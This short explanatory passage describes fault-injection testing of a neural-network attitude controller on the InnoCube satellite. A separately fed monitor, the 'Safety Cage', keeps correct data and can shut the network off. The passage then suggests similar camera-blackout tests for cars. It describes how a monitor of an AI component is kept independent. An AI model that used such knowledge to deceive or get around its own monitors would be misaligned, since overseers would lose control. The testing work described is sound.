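InnoCube's team could test how its network responds to a faulty sensor at little risk. The network and its monitor, the Safety Cage, receive their data separately, so engineers could add a bias to the rotation rate sent to the network alone. A bias of 1 degree per second for 20 seconds would be enough. If the satellite began to spin too fast, the Safety Cage would still have a correct reading and could switch the network off.

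Testers should run the equivalent test for a car in a simulator or on a closed track. They could black out or freeze one camera, as Suh and colleagues did with robots, and count false alarms in runs with a clear view. They should record the time to the first alert and the distance left to stop.
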